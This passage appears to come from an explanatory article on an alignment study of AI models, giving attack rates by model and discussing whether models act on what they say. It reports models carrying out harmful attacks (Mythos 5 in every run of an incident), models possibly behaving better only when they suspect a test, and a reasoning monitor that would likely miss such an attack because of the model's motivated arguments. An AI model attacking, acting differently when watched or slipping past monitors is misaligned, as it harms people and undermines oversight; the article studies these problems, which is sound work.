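| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8% | Mythos 5: 60%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |

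OpenAI's models attacked more as they became more capable, perhaps because they could overcome more practical obstacles. The attack rate of Anthropic's models rose steeply with Mythos 5, but its later models hardly attacked at all. These rates measure bad behaviour rather than incoherence, since a model that always attacked and said it would do so would be coherent. But together with the replications, in which Opus 5.5 neither endorsed the attack nor continued it, the rates might suggest that Anthropic's newer models act more in line with what they say.

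However, Anthropic's newer models also recognise tests better. Mythos 5 reasoned about whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models would behave as well if they didn't suspect a test. If they wouldn't, the gap between what the models say and what they do would have been replaced by a gap between how they behave in tests and in ordinary use, which is harder to detect.

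### Trusting what a model says it believes

Developers and users want to learn what a model will do by asking it. This can fail badly, as it did in the incident, where Mythos 5's answers about harm changed as the researchers added clarifications but its attack rate stayed at 100%. How to respond depends on which reading is correct.

If the model's beliefs are divided, its answers are sincere but apply only to situations like the one in which someone asked. Developers can address this by prompting the relevant belief when it is needed, for example by making the model answer a question about harm before it takes any action it can't undo. If the model knows an action is harmful and doesn't care, its answers are a good guide to the facts but don't predict its behaviour well. More reminders won't help in that case, and developers would have to change what the model values or rely on firm prohibitions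 and outside controls.

Motivated reasoning is worse for anyone who relies on a model's statements, because the answers become less reliable as the task goes on. If questioned in the middle of an attack, the model would confidently answer that nobody real was involved. Automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble have the same problem. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look acceptable. It would be better to ask a fresh copy of the model that had seen the evidence but had not taken part in the attack, and to give that copy the power to stop the attack.
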